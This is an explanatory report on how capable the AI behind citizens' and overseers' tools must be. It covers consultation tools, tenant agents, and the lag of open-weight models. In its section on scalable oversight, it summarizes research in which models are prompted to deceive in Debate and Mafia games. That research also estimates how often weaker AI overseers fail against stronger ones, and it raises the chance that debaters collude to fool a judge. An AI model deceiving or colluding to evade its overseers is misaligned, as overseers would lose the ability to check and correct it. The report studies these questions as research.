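# How Much AI Capability Do Tools for Citizens and Overseers Need?

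## What are these tools, and why would their capability matter?

Citizens, advice workers, journalists and regulators use AI language models to deal with governments and companies. The models help them summarize public comments, look up benefit rules, draft complaints and search records for wrongdoing. Programs that bargain on a person's behalf are being developed. The people who build and study these tools disagree about how capable the underlying models have to be. Some think a model small enough for a laptop does most of this work well enough. Others think anyone who disputes a decision with a firm or agency run by AI needs a model about as strong as the other side's.

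Processing replies to a council's consultation is one of the quieter uses of these tools. English planning authorities ask residents, developers and public bodies to comment on the local plan, the document that decides where new building can go. The London borough of Greenwich received 3,000 comments from 600 respondents and had three months to process them and prepare a revised plan. Its planners tried PlanAI, a tool that the Greater Cambridge planning service had developed with the University of Liverpool. PlanAI picks out the parts of each submission relevant to a given policy, such as affordable housing, then writes summaries by chapter, policy or building site. The UK's housing and local government ministry (MHCLG), which paid for the work, reports in *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) that PlanAI summarized three consultations in 16 minutes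 in an early trial, compared with 18.5 hours by hand.

MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports an efficiency gain of around 90% across the pilot authorities, but that figure covers only one part of the process. Some authorities spent two to three weeks redacting replies, formatting data and rerunning the tool, PlanAI, and the Greenwich team found that PlanAI had attached some comments to the wrong policies. Officers still check the output. Like most of the people who wrote in, they want PlanAI to give an accurate account of the comments.

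Landlords in the United States already use AI leasing agents to answer prospective renters at night and schedule tours, as Multi-Housing News' *The 24/7 Leasing Agent* describes. Tenants may soon have agents too. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, expect AI agents to compare prices, negotiate terms and challenge unfair charges for ordinary users. Suppose a tenant and a landlord negotiate rent through agents, and the tenant's runs on a phone while the landlord's runs on the best model available. The landlord gains whenever the tenant's agent misreads a clause or concedes too early, and can keep adjusting the stronger agent to make that happen more often.

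That contest is still mostly hypothetical, but a cruder version of it appears in advice clinics. In *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk*, Bouzekrai (2026) describes a client who brought nine legal grounds for a dispute dating back to 2022 to a student housing clinic in Sussex, including late deposit protection and missing safety certificates. AI had plainly influenced the client's case. The issues were real and logically organized, but some of the advice was incomplete and some was subtly wrong in ways that mattered.

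### Who uses the tools

Most users are people who need to write a letter. Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload*, reports that Newport City Council in Wales is receiving a growing number of AI-assisted comments and complaints, which burden its staff. In New York, a tool named Depositron takes tenants through a short process and generates a letter demanding their security deposit back. Thomson Reuters' *Security deposit crisis* cites an official estimate that deposits in the city tie up half a billion dollars at any time. Ross (2026), in *AI & tenancy advice*, a post for an Australian tenants' union, points out that chatbots are always online, explain complex material to people under pressure, and produce the confident, professional documents that many tenants struggle to write.

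Clients bring these drafts to advice workers at clinics and tenants' unions, who also use similar tools themselves to find the rule that applies. Other tools serve whole communities. In *What good AI in government actually looks like*, Noveck (2026) describes one that uses the strongest available models to help communities get federal money.

Overseers are anyone whose job is to check an institution, including regulators, auditors, courts, legislatures, journalists and watchdog groups. Their work increasingly includes checking other people's AI. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 126 active uses of AI at the tax agency, including models used to pick which returns to audit. The Beeck Center at Georgetown University, which cites that count, complains that such systems are used to watch the public when they could be helping eligible people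 navigate services.

Some official uses of AI are easy to criticize from outside. Noveck describes how staff of the Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities related to diversity programs, and told it to begin each answer with yes or no. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about Jewish women in slave labor during the Holocaust and a 40-volume scholarly series on American music. Anyone who reads the prompt can see what went wrong. A model that selects people to audit using data outsiders never see is much harder to check.

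### How the tools work

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on a huge collection of writing, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the predictions are good. They then train it further by rewarding useful answers. The finished weights are, for practical purposes, the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it on suitable machines.

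Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference. It costs far less than training, which only a few large firms can afford for the most advanced models, but the cost isn't trivial. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) explains that more capable models usually cost more per unit of text, and harder tasks need more text.

Much of a tool sits outside the model. Consult, a UK government tool for sorting consultation replies, is a well-documented case. DSIT's *Consult*, a public record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists its steps:

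1. The software asks the model to expand the consultation question with background on the proposal.
2. The model labels each reply as for or against.
3. The software sends replies with the same label in batches, and the model lists the topics in each batch.
4. The model merges duplicate topics from different batches into one list.
5. The model rewords the topics so that they are neutral and follow a set style.
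6. The model assigns each reply to any topics that fit, and gives a reason.

Civil servants can edit the result. The team wrote instructions for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and did no training of its own. PlanAI's developers instead trained their model on 15 years of Cambridge consultation data.

A model's memory of the law may be out of date or come from the wrong country, so tools that answer questions about rules usually add retrieval. The software searches a collection of official documents for passages that match the user's question, then gives the model both the question and the passages and instructs it to answer from them. This helps only with what is in the documents. The Tenants' Union of NSW warns that tenancy disputes often depend on history, verbal agreements and the landlord's behaviour, and a search of the statutes won't find these.

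An agent takes actions for someone rather than only giving advice. The model proposes a step, such as opening a web page or sending an offer. Software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next one. An agent therefore needs access as well as intelligence. Pattison and colleagues think access is now the main obstacle, because online platforms can block agents or give them worse service, often secretly, even when the user is entitled to use the platform.

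### Frontier, hosted, open-weight and small models

Models differ in how capable they are and in who holds the weights, and people often confuse the two. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. A small model runs on one ordinary graphics card or a single server, which currently limits it to roughly 30 billion parameters. A weaker model's lag is the number of months since frontier models were as capable as it is now.

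A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, and users send it requests over the internet. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, so they can run the model themselves. Small models are often open-weight, but many open-weight models are far too big to run on an office computer, and some hosted models are cheap and fairly weak.

The same civic tool can often use any of them. Lambeth, another London council, wrote a program that sorts consultation replies into themes. LOTI's *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models* says the program can call models hosted by Amazon or run open-weight ones such as GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 on the council's own systems. Sharp and colleagues observe that a hosted model spares its users the expense of running it but leaves the provider in control of updates and access, while downloaded weights require computing power and engineering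 skill, which again gives richer organizations an advantage. Access can also end abruptly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Shaastra's *Why AI is thinking small* (2026), this set off a debate in India about building small models at home.

### Why influence is at stake

The worry behind these tools goes well beyond planning or rent: people could lose control of their societies step by step, without any AI system ever seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve human wants tolerably well today, but nothing guarantees it. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because institutions depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states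 need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so both have a reason to keep people educated and reasonably content. That reason weakens once AI does the labor and the thinking more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on oil revenue and have less reason to answer to their citizens. AI would also make institutions better at the things they already do that benefit them but harm people. The losses then compound, because a company that no longer depends on workers can spend its profits on lobbying the state that might have protected them. In the end people can't command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps not even enough to feed themselves, and Kulveit and colleagues count that as an existential catastrophe.

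*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But the early steps matter even to someone who doubts the ending, because people already lose influence when nobody reads a consultation or can afford to bring an appeal.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies such as faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that advocate faithfully for people and can keep up with the competition that is displacing them. PlanAI is a modest step towards faster consultation, and a tenant's agent would be a delegate on a very small scale. People disagree about how capable a delegate has to be to keep up.

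### The two views

One view is that small or lagging models are enough, because most civic work consists of reading, sorting, looking things up and writing clearly, and past a certain level a better model changes little. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services Are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports experiments in which AI-based public services ran on an agency's own premises with modest computing power and money. Tang (2026), a former minister in Taiwan, told a workshop in Tokyo that AI should be as local as possible and that anyone with 16 gigabytes of memory can run and tune a model. Tang says a community should build a "Kami", a small, bounded AI that keeps its memory and sources with the people it serves, and that they can retire when the need has passed. Control matters as much as cost, because a town that runs its own model does not have to worry about a provider changing the terms.

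The other view is that contesting an institution run by AI requires parity, meaning a model about as capable as the institution's. The institution has an interest in the citizen's tool failing and can use its own AI to find the tool's weak points, so the citizen needs a more capable tool each time the institution upgrades. Sharp and colleagues warn that differences between agents could lead directly to worse outcomes for the weaker party, although they also think a good-enough tier may serve for most everyday uses. Supporters of parity want broad access to the strongest models and to the computing power that runs them. OpenAI sells that access, though the argument for it doesn't depend on who makes it. Its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) makes the case in general terms, saying that every individual, business and country needs a slice of computing power, and that typical power users of ChatGPT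 consume seven times as much of it as typical users.

These views lead to different predictions, which are simple to test for shared tasks. Researchers can give the same consultation replies to increasingly capable models and compare the results with the judgment of experienced officers. If scores stop improving with models well below the frontier, a small model is enough.

For a contest, the experiment has to include the opponent's model. Researchers could have a tenant's weak agent bargain with a landlord's strong one, record the rent, then improve both agents by the same amount and repeat the test. If the tenant's loss disappears, the tenant only needed a competent agent; if it stays the same size, the gap between the agents is what matters. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) does part of this with simulated sales, in which buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more than buyers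 whose agents matched the seller's. Such measurements are still scarce, and Sharp and colleagues call for more of them, both on standard tasks and in controlled contests between cheap and expensive agents. They also note that several weaker agents that differ from one another can sometimes outperform a single stronger one, so an experiment with one agent on each side could overstate the poorer party's loss.

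Evidence from real disputes would be more useful than either test, but harder to interpret. The outcomes that matter are deposits returned, benefits paid and official errors corrected, and these also depend on what the user knows and whether the other side responds. If a trial gave tenants a stronger model but they recovered no more deposits, the weaker model might already have been good enough, or landlords might ignore even well-written letters.

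## When is a good-enough model enough, and when does only the gap count?

Suppose a tenant asks an AI tool how many days a landlord has to return a deposit. The answer is in the statute and doesn't depend on the landlord's software. Now suppose the tenant's AI agent negotiates with the landlord's agent over the cost of a stained carpet. If the landlord switches to a better model, the tenant may get less money back, even though the tenant's own agent hasn't changed.

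A chess puzzle has a fixed difficulty, so whether someone can solve it doesn't depend on how good other players are. In a game, the difficulty depends on the opponent. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of a 2025 paper with the same title, compares an AI model's capability to a chess player's rating and a benchmark (a standard test) to a chess puzzle. In the paper's formula, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, while much weaker models score near 0% and much stronger ones near 100%.

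Looking up a deadline takes a certain level of capability, and anyone whose model can already do it acceptably can stop upgrading. In haggling, the result depends on the gap between one side's model and the other's. People who think small models are enough tend to have tasks like looking up a deadline in mind, while those who want parity tend to be thinking of tasks like haggling.

### From capability to the odds of winning

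Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how likely a weaker AI system is to keep a stronger one in check. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker side, and a Houdini that tries to get past it. Their mathematics applies just as well to a tenant's agent facing a landlord's.

Each player has two ratings. The first is for general capability. Engels and colleagues took it from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The second rating is for skill at the particular game. They expect skill to depend on capability in three stages. Below some minimum, a player can't play at all, and a little more general capability makes no difference (a toddler never wins at chess). Above the minimum, skill rises in a straight line. Eventually the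 task saturates: two players who have both mastered tic-tac-toe always draw, however clever they are at other things. As a formula, the skill *s* of a player with general capability *g* is

$$s(g) = \begin{cases} s_{\min} & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ s_{\min} + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ s_{\max} & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Here *g*₁ is the minimum, *g*₂ is the saturation point, and the slope *α* is the number of points of skill gained per extra point of general capability. A 50-point lead in general capability becomes a 100-point lead in the game if the slope is 2, and a 25-point lead if it is 0.5.

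Skill then determines the odds, through the Elo formula from chess. If the opponent's skill exceeds the player's by some gap, the player's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\,\text{gap}/400}}$$

The 400 is a chess convention. Players of equal skill each win half the time. A gap of 100 points leaves the weaker player with about a 36% chance of winning, a gap of 200 with 24%, and a gap of 400 with 9%. Only the difference matters, so a player at 1100 facing one at 1300 has the same chance as a player at 2100 facing one at 2300.

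The gap in this formula is a gap in skill at the task, which can be much smaller than the gap in general capability. Suppose a citizen's tool has a general rating of 1350 and its opponent has 1500, both are well above the minimum, and they share one skill curve with a slope of 1. If the task saturates at 1300, both have reached the ceiling and are evenly matched. If it saturates at 1600, the whole 150-point difference counts and the tool wins about 30% of the time. If it saturates at 1400, the opponent's last 100 points don't help, so only 50 points count and the tool wins about 43% of the time.

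Those ratings are realistic. Arena rates Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model that fits on one graphics card, at 1342 and Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, at 1506.

If both sides upgrade by 100 points in the task that saturates at 1600, the tool reaches 1450 and the opponent 1600, and the tool still wins 30% of the time. After another 100-point upgrade, the tool reaches 1550 while the opponent stays at 1600, so the tool's chance rises to 43%. Another 50 points makes them even. The weaker side therefore catches up eventually in a task with a ceiling if it keeps upgrading, but in a task without one, a citizen has to keep buying better models just to keep the same chance of winning against an opponent who is also upgrading.

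A threshold is easy to confuse with a saturation point, beyond which a better model does the job no better. When nobody is working against a tool, it only has to reach the threshold, even if a better model would do the job better. In a contest, reaching a fixed standard of competence guarantees nothing unless the task also saturates there.

Even odds also require rules that treat both sides alike. Engels and colleagues first tested their curve on a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. They had models write programs to play the game against each other. The results roughly followed the three stages, with skill levelling off once models found the best strategy. But the first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, then 6, 11 and 16, so if both programs use this strategy, whichever starts wins. Legal disputes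 also have rules that favour one side. If a landlord has to prove damage before keeping any of a deposit, a tenant may do well with a mediocre tool.

### What happened in Debate and Mafia

The shared curve is a simplification. Attacking and defending are different skills, so Engels and colleagues measured a separate curve for each side in several games.

In Debate, two models argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third model, the judge, acted as the overseer by reading the transcript and picking a winner. More capable models were better judges but no better debaters on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Engels and colleagues had expected debaters' skill to stay flat as capability rose, because each debater has another one working against it. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on a set of yes-or-no questions,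 neither side's skill changed much with capability.

Mafia is a party game about lying in which five villagers play against one mafia member whose identity they don't know. Each night the mafia player eliminates a villager, and each day the survivors talk and vote someone out. Both sides' skill rose roughly linearly with general capability, but the villagers' skill rose faster, so upgrading both sides equally helped the villagers. This is better news for citizens and overseers than you would expect from the similar shape of the two trends.

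Engels and colleagues then considered large gaps. One proposal for controlling very capable AI is nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With a general gap of 400 points between the first checker and the final target, and the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimate success rates of 51.7% in Debate and 13.5% in Mafia.

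The Debate figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. Random players almost never win at Mafia, so 13.5% reflects some skill, but the oversight still fails more than six times in seven. The comparison included a single direct check, so that couldn't have done better than these figures. Adding steps can also lower the success rate. On the shared curve in the example above, one check across a gap of 400 succeeds 9% of the time, while two checks across gaps of 200 both succeed less than 6% of the time.

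The exact percentages deserve little weight. The 14 models in the study had Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no two were anywhere near 400 points apart, and the estimates come from extending straight lines and assuming that nothing saturates. The models were also only following prompts that told them to deceive, and Engels and colleagues note that training models to be adversarial would be more realistic. In Debate, advanced debaters might cooperate to fool the judge. The models are also old; the highest-rated one, a March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, was in 101st place on Arena (2026) by November.

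Later experiments support the idea that differences in skill decide contests, but they make general capability look like a worse guide to skill. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, cut Mafia down to a single argument. A detective knows who the mafia player is and says so, the mafia player denies it, and a villager decides whom to believe. They ran 14,000 games with ten models and fitted the formula

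$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m - d)$$

where *p* is the mafia player's chance of winning, *m* is that player's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. The formula predicted games between combinations of models that they had left out of the fitting, with about a quarter of the error of always guessing 50%. If *v* is zero, the villager votes at random and neither side's skill matters. In a real dispute, the official or tribunal member sits in the villager's chair.

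The mafia player won only 35% of these games, so the side with the facts had an advantage. Oddly, Grok 3 Mini, a cheap model, picked the right culprit 85.7% of the time when it played the villager, while Claude Sonnet 4, a much more prominent model, did so only 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Debate looks less encouraging for small models in newer work. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about obscure science and technology, and recorded judges' answers before and after. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it didn't improve when they heard a single adviser argue for one answer. Results for AI judges were mixed. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than chance, after reading the much stronger model's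 arguments. Testing the small model by itself would not have shown this drop.

### Why a chat rating is a poor measure of strength

Arena describes its text ranking as a test of which model is best at everyday chat. On 22 November 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 1,502, one point below the older Claude Opus 4.6. Under the Elo formula, that gap means the two models are nearly even at chat, but it doesn't show that they are even at other tasks. Arena also ranks models on agent tasks, where they take actions as well as talk. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the rankings, puts Fable 5.2 far ahead on these tasks, with a net improvement score of 27.4% against 19.1% for the second-place model. The report cautions that the rankings reflect users' preferences and don't measure absolute ability.

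Chat ratings can also be a poor guide to how well models cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of ten copies of the same model had to help each other finish tasks. Across eight models, Arena scores correlated only weakly with the number of tasks finished (0.16). OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50% of the best possible result, and the more capable o3 reached 17%.

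Epoch AI's alternative index combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score. It doesn't depend on what people like to read, but it is still a single number, and Mini-Mafia suggests that a single number can miss the skill that decides a contest. The example of 1350 against 1500 helps explain how saturation and gaps work, but it can't predict how a particular tool will do against a particular landlord.

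### Six questions about any civic task

The curve, and the experiments that complicate it, suggest what to ask before choosing a model:

1. Does anyone gain if the tool fails? If nobody does, the difficulty is fixed and the tool only has to clear the threshold. Summarizing consultation replies with PlanAI is usually like this.
2. Can that party adapt? A standard contract with a nasty clause in it is equally nasty for every reader, so a tool either can or can't spot the clause. A company that sees which clauses people's tools miss can rewrite the contract.
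3. Does the task saturate? *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses a practical definition: the top models have reached a ceiling and their scores are statistically indistinguishable. Long tasks get there late. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) treats the chance of finishing a task as the chance of getting one step right, multiplied by itself once for every step. A model that gets 95% of steps right looks nearly as good as one that gets 99% right, but over 20 steps they succeed 36% and 82% of the time.
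4. Can someone check the answer cheaply? If the tool links to the statute, the tenant can catch a wrong deadline in a minute. A weaker model can sometimes do the checking: Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic's arguments helped weaker judges in three of five pairings.
5. Can a human or a rule step in? A cooling-off period or a right to a hearing limits what a stronger opponent can take. Procedure matters even between machines. Detectives in Mini-Mafia won about 7 percentage points more often when they spoke last, and in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) an extra turn for rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge.
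6. Is an error reversible? A tenant with a 30% chance of winning, who can make three independent attempts, has about a 66% chance of winning at least once. An auditor who stops 90% of frauds, and has to stop ten in a row, succeeds only 35% of the time.

The first two questions establish whether there is a contest. If there isn't, the remaining questions are about how high to set the threshold. A small model with a modest error rate is fine for sorting comments that officers will read anyway, but much less acceptable for telling someone that they have missed their last chance to appeal. If there is a contest and the task is far from saturated, the gap will put the weaker side at some disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage depends on easy checks, rules and second chances, some of which may be easier for a citizen to get than a frontier model.

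### One service can contain both kinds of task

Consider a service that helps tenants recover deposits, and imagine that it does more than write the first letter.

The tool starts by finding the landlord's deadline for returning the tenant's money. The landlord would gain if the tool got this wrong, but can't change the statute to make the task harder. A small model with retrieval may well be enough, provided the documents it retrieves are current and come from the right place. It may also be enough for writing the letter, as long as a person at the letting agency reads it. If the agency installs software that looks for weak claims to reject, the letter's success depends on how capable the tool is relative to that software, and the tenant may never learn of the change.

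Next the landlord sends a list of deductions, with invoices. The tool now has to judge material that the other side produces, and a better model can produce more plausible invoices. Argument alone is a bad way to settle this, given what happened to Gemma 3 4B. It would be safer for the tool to ask for receipts and photographs from the day the tenant moved in, since the tenant can check those without having to outwit the landlord.

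Then the two agents bargain over the remaining amount. This is a contest, and more bargaining skill may always get a better deal. But the tenant can set a minimum that their agent may not go below, insist on approving any settlement, and take the case to a tribunal if the offer is poor. With these protections, a weak agent might lose the tenant some money but couldn't sign away the whole deposit.

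The service can use different models for different tasks. An advice charity could use its own small model for the lookups and letters, and pay for a stronger one only when the landlord's agent makes an offer.

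## How far behind are affordable models, and does cheaper computing close the gap?

An advice charity that can't pay for the best model on every case can rent a cheaper one, or download an open-weight model and run it. Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model lags by finding the date when a closed model (one whose developer doesn't release the weights) first matched its score on a test.

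*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. Lags quoted for release day therefore slightly understate how far behind open-weight models usually are.

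Averages over longer periods are similar. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, used other groups' data to put the gap at four to eight months.

Four months may be an underestimate. Epoch AI also expresses the gap as 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points takes nearly seven months. Scores for single models are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 came out in the same week of April 2026 and scored 152 and 158, but their margins of error overlap, running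 from 148 to 159 for Kimi and from 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5. A change from three months to four is too small to show that open-weight models are falling further behind.

### Longer lags on harder tests

Cybersecurity is the best-measured specialist skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the networks, it only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, its US government counterpart, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but judged it significantly weaker than the strongest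 closed American models.

AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the big jumps that two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, had made in April. By October they still hadn't. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares models on a cyber version of Epoch's index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scores 160, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5, 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the newest leading closed models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Because AISI and Epoch use different tests, the two estimates don't establish that the gap narrowed and then widened again.

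Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture. That skill is closer to what a tenant's tool would need to compare pictures of a flat before and after a tenancy.

Lags are even longer when the test questions are secret. Developers can train on public questions, either deliberately or by failing to filter them out of the training data. In 2026, open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on eight private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 months on nine public ones. Some of that difference may come from how the models are tested. To keep their questions private, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores.

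Office work may be even harder for these models. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with one attempt at each and no help. According to Mantell and Stewart, none of the models reliably met Epoch's standards, but the closed ones did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight ones struggled even with those. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate how many months the open-weight models are behind.

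None of the leading open-weight models is small. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, far too many for one ordinary graphics card, so a charity would have to rent it from a hosting company. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a gaming card costing under $2,500 could match the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the lag might be longer in real use, because developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks.

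That estimate is more than a year old, but later scores are consistent with it. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a Chinese model with 35 billion parameters, was released in February 2026 and scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index. The March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released eleven months earlier, scored 144.6. So a charity that rents the best open-weight model is perhaps three to seven months behind on most published tests, and one that runs its own model on a single card may be about a year behind.

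### Models the public can't use

These lags all start on the day a closed model became public. The developer, and sometimes favoured customers, had the model earlier. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026, 13 days before releasing it publicly on 13 October. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If a developer's internal model is three months ahead of anything it sells, an open-weight model four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind that developer.

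Outsiders can't tell what the real figure is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got unusually extensive access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

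The relevant lag depends on the opponent. A letting agency buys the same hosted models as anyone else, so in a deposit dispute the lag behind publicly released models is the one that matters. A regulator investigating an AI developer, or anyone contesting an agency that gets models early, also has to add the time those models are in use before their public release.

### What a few months mean in ability

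A four-month lag could mean a trivial difference in capability or a large one. METR's time horizons offer a rough way to convert months into capability. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organization pays skilled people to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, which the model usually finishes several times faster.

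Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the frontier doubles at that rate, a model with a lag of *L* months can handle tasks that are shorter by a factor of

$$2^{L/3.6}$$

| Model and measure | Lag in months | Tasks shorter by a factor of |
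|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, Artificial Analysis index (Raschka) | 3 | 1.8 |
| Best open-weight model, general index (Epoch AI) | 4 | 2.2 |
| Best open-weight model, cyber index (Barry) | 6–7 | 3.2–3.9 |
| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 8–10 | 4.7–6.9 |
| Model on one gaming card, 2025 estimate (Epoch AI) | 6–12 | 3.2–10 |

With frontier models managing 27-hour tasks, a model four months behind would manage tasks of about 12 hours, and one seven months behind about 7 hours. These numbers are only illustrative, because the lags come from indexes and benchmarks of many kinds, while the doubling time comes largely from software tasks.

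The factors are more reliable than the time horizons in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 3.6-month doubling time is off by up to 10%, the factor for a four-month lag is between 2.0 and 2.4.

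A more basic objection is that the tests are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If Naam is right, both affordable and frontier models are worse at messy work than their estimated horizons indicate, and being a few months behind matters less. With a doubling time of 7.2 months, a four-month lag would shorten the tasks a model can complete by a factor of only 1.5.

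The same factor difference in time horizon can also matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on the length of the task. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty for the models barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone with a task that would take an expert ten minutes may therefore lose little by using a model whose horizon is half as long.

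Many civic jobs are short in this sense even when they look large. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that reasoning, sorting the 3,000 comments that Greenwich received is a task of a few minutes done 3,000 times. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new problem. A benefits dispute that lasts months, with the agency raising a new point in every letter, seems closer to that example, and a half-year lag in AI capability is more likely to hurt in such a case.

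### What has become cheaper

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, for both what the model reads and what it writes. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) find that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $10 to $20 in a year. Epoch AI found that the price per token for equivalent performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, although the decline differed a lot between tasks.

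Du (2026) seems to conflict with this, reporting that prices of economy models halve every 1.1 years while prices of flagship models show no clear decline.

Both can be true because Gundlach and colleagues track the price of a given level of ability, while Du tracks the price of a given place in the product range. A company can replace its flagship with a better model at the same price, and then it or another company can sell the old flagship's ability in a cheaper model. Buyers who only need last year's ability get the whole saving, but those who always buy the best model pay a similar price each year and get more ability for it.

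In AISI's cyber tests, a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with both Opus 4.5 and the more capable Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later. But DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks five months after Opus 4.5 was released. The same number of tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek and about $46 with GLM-5.2.

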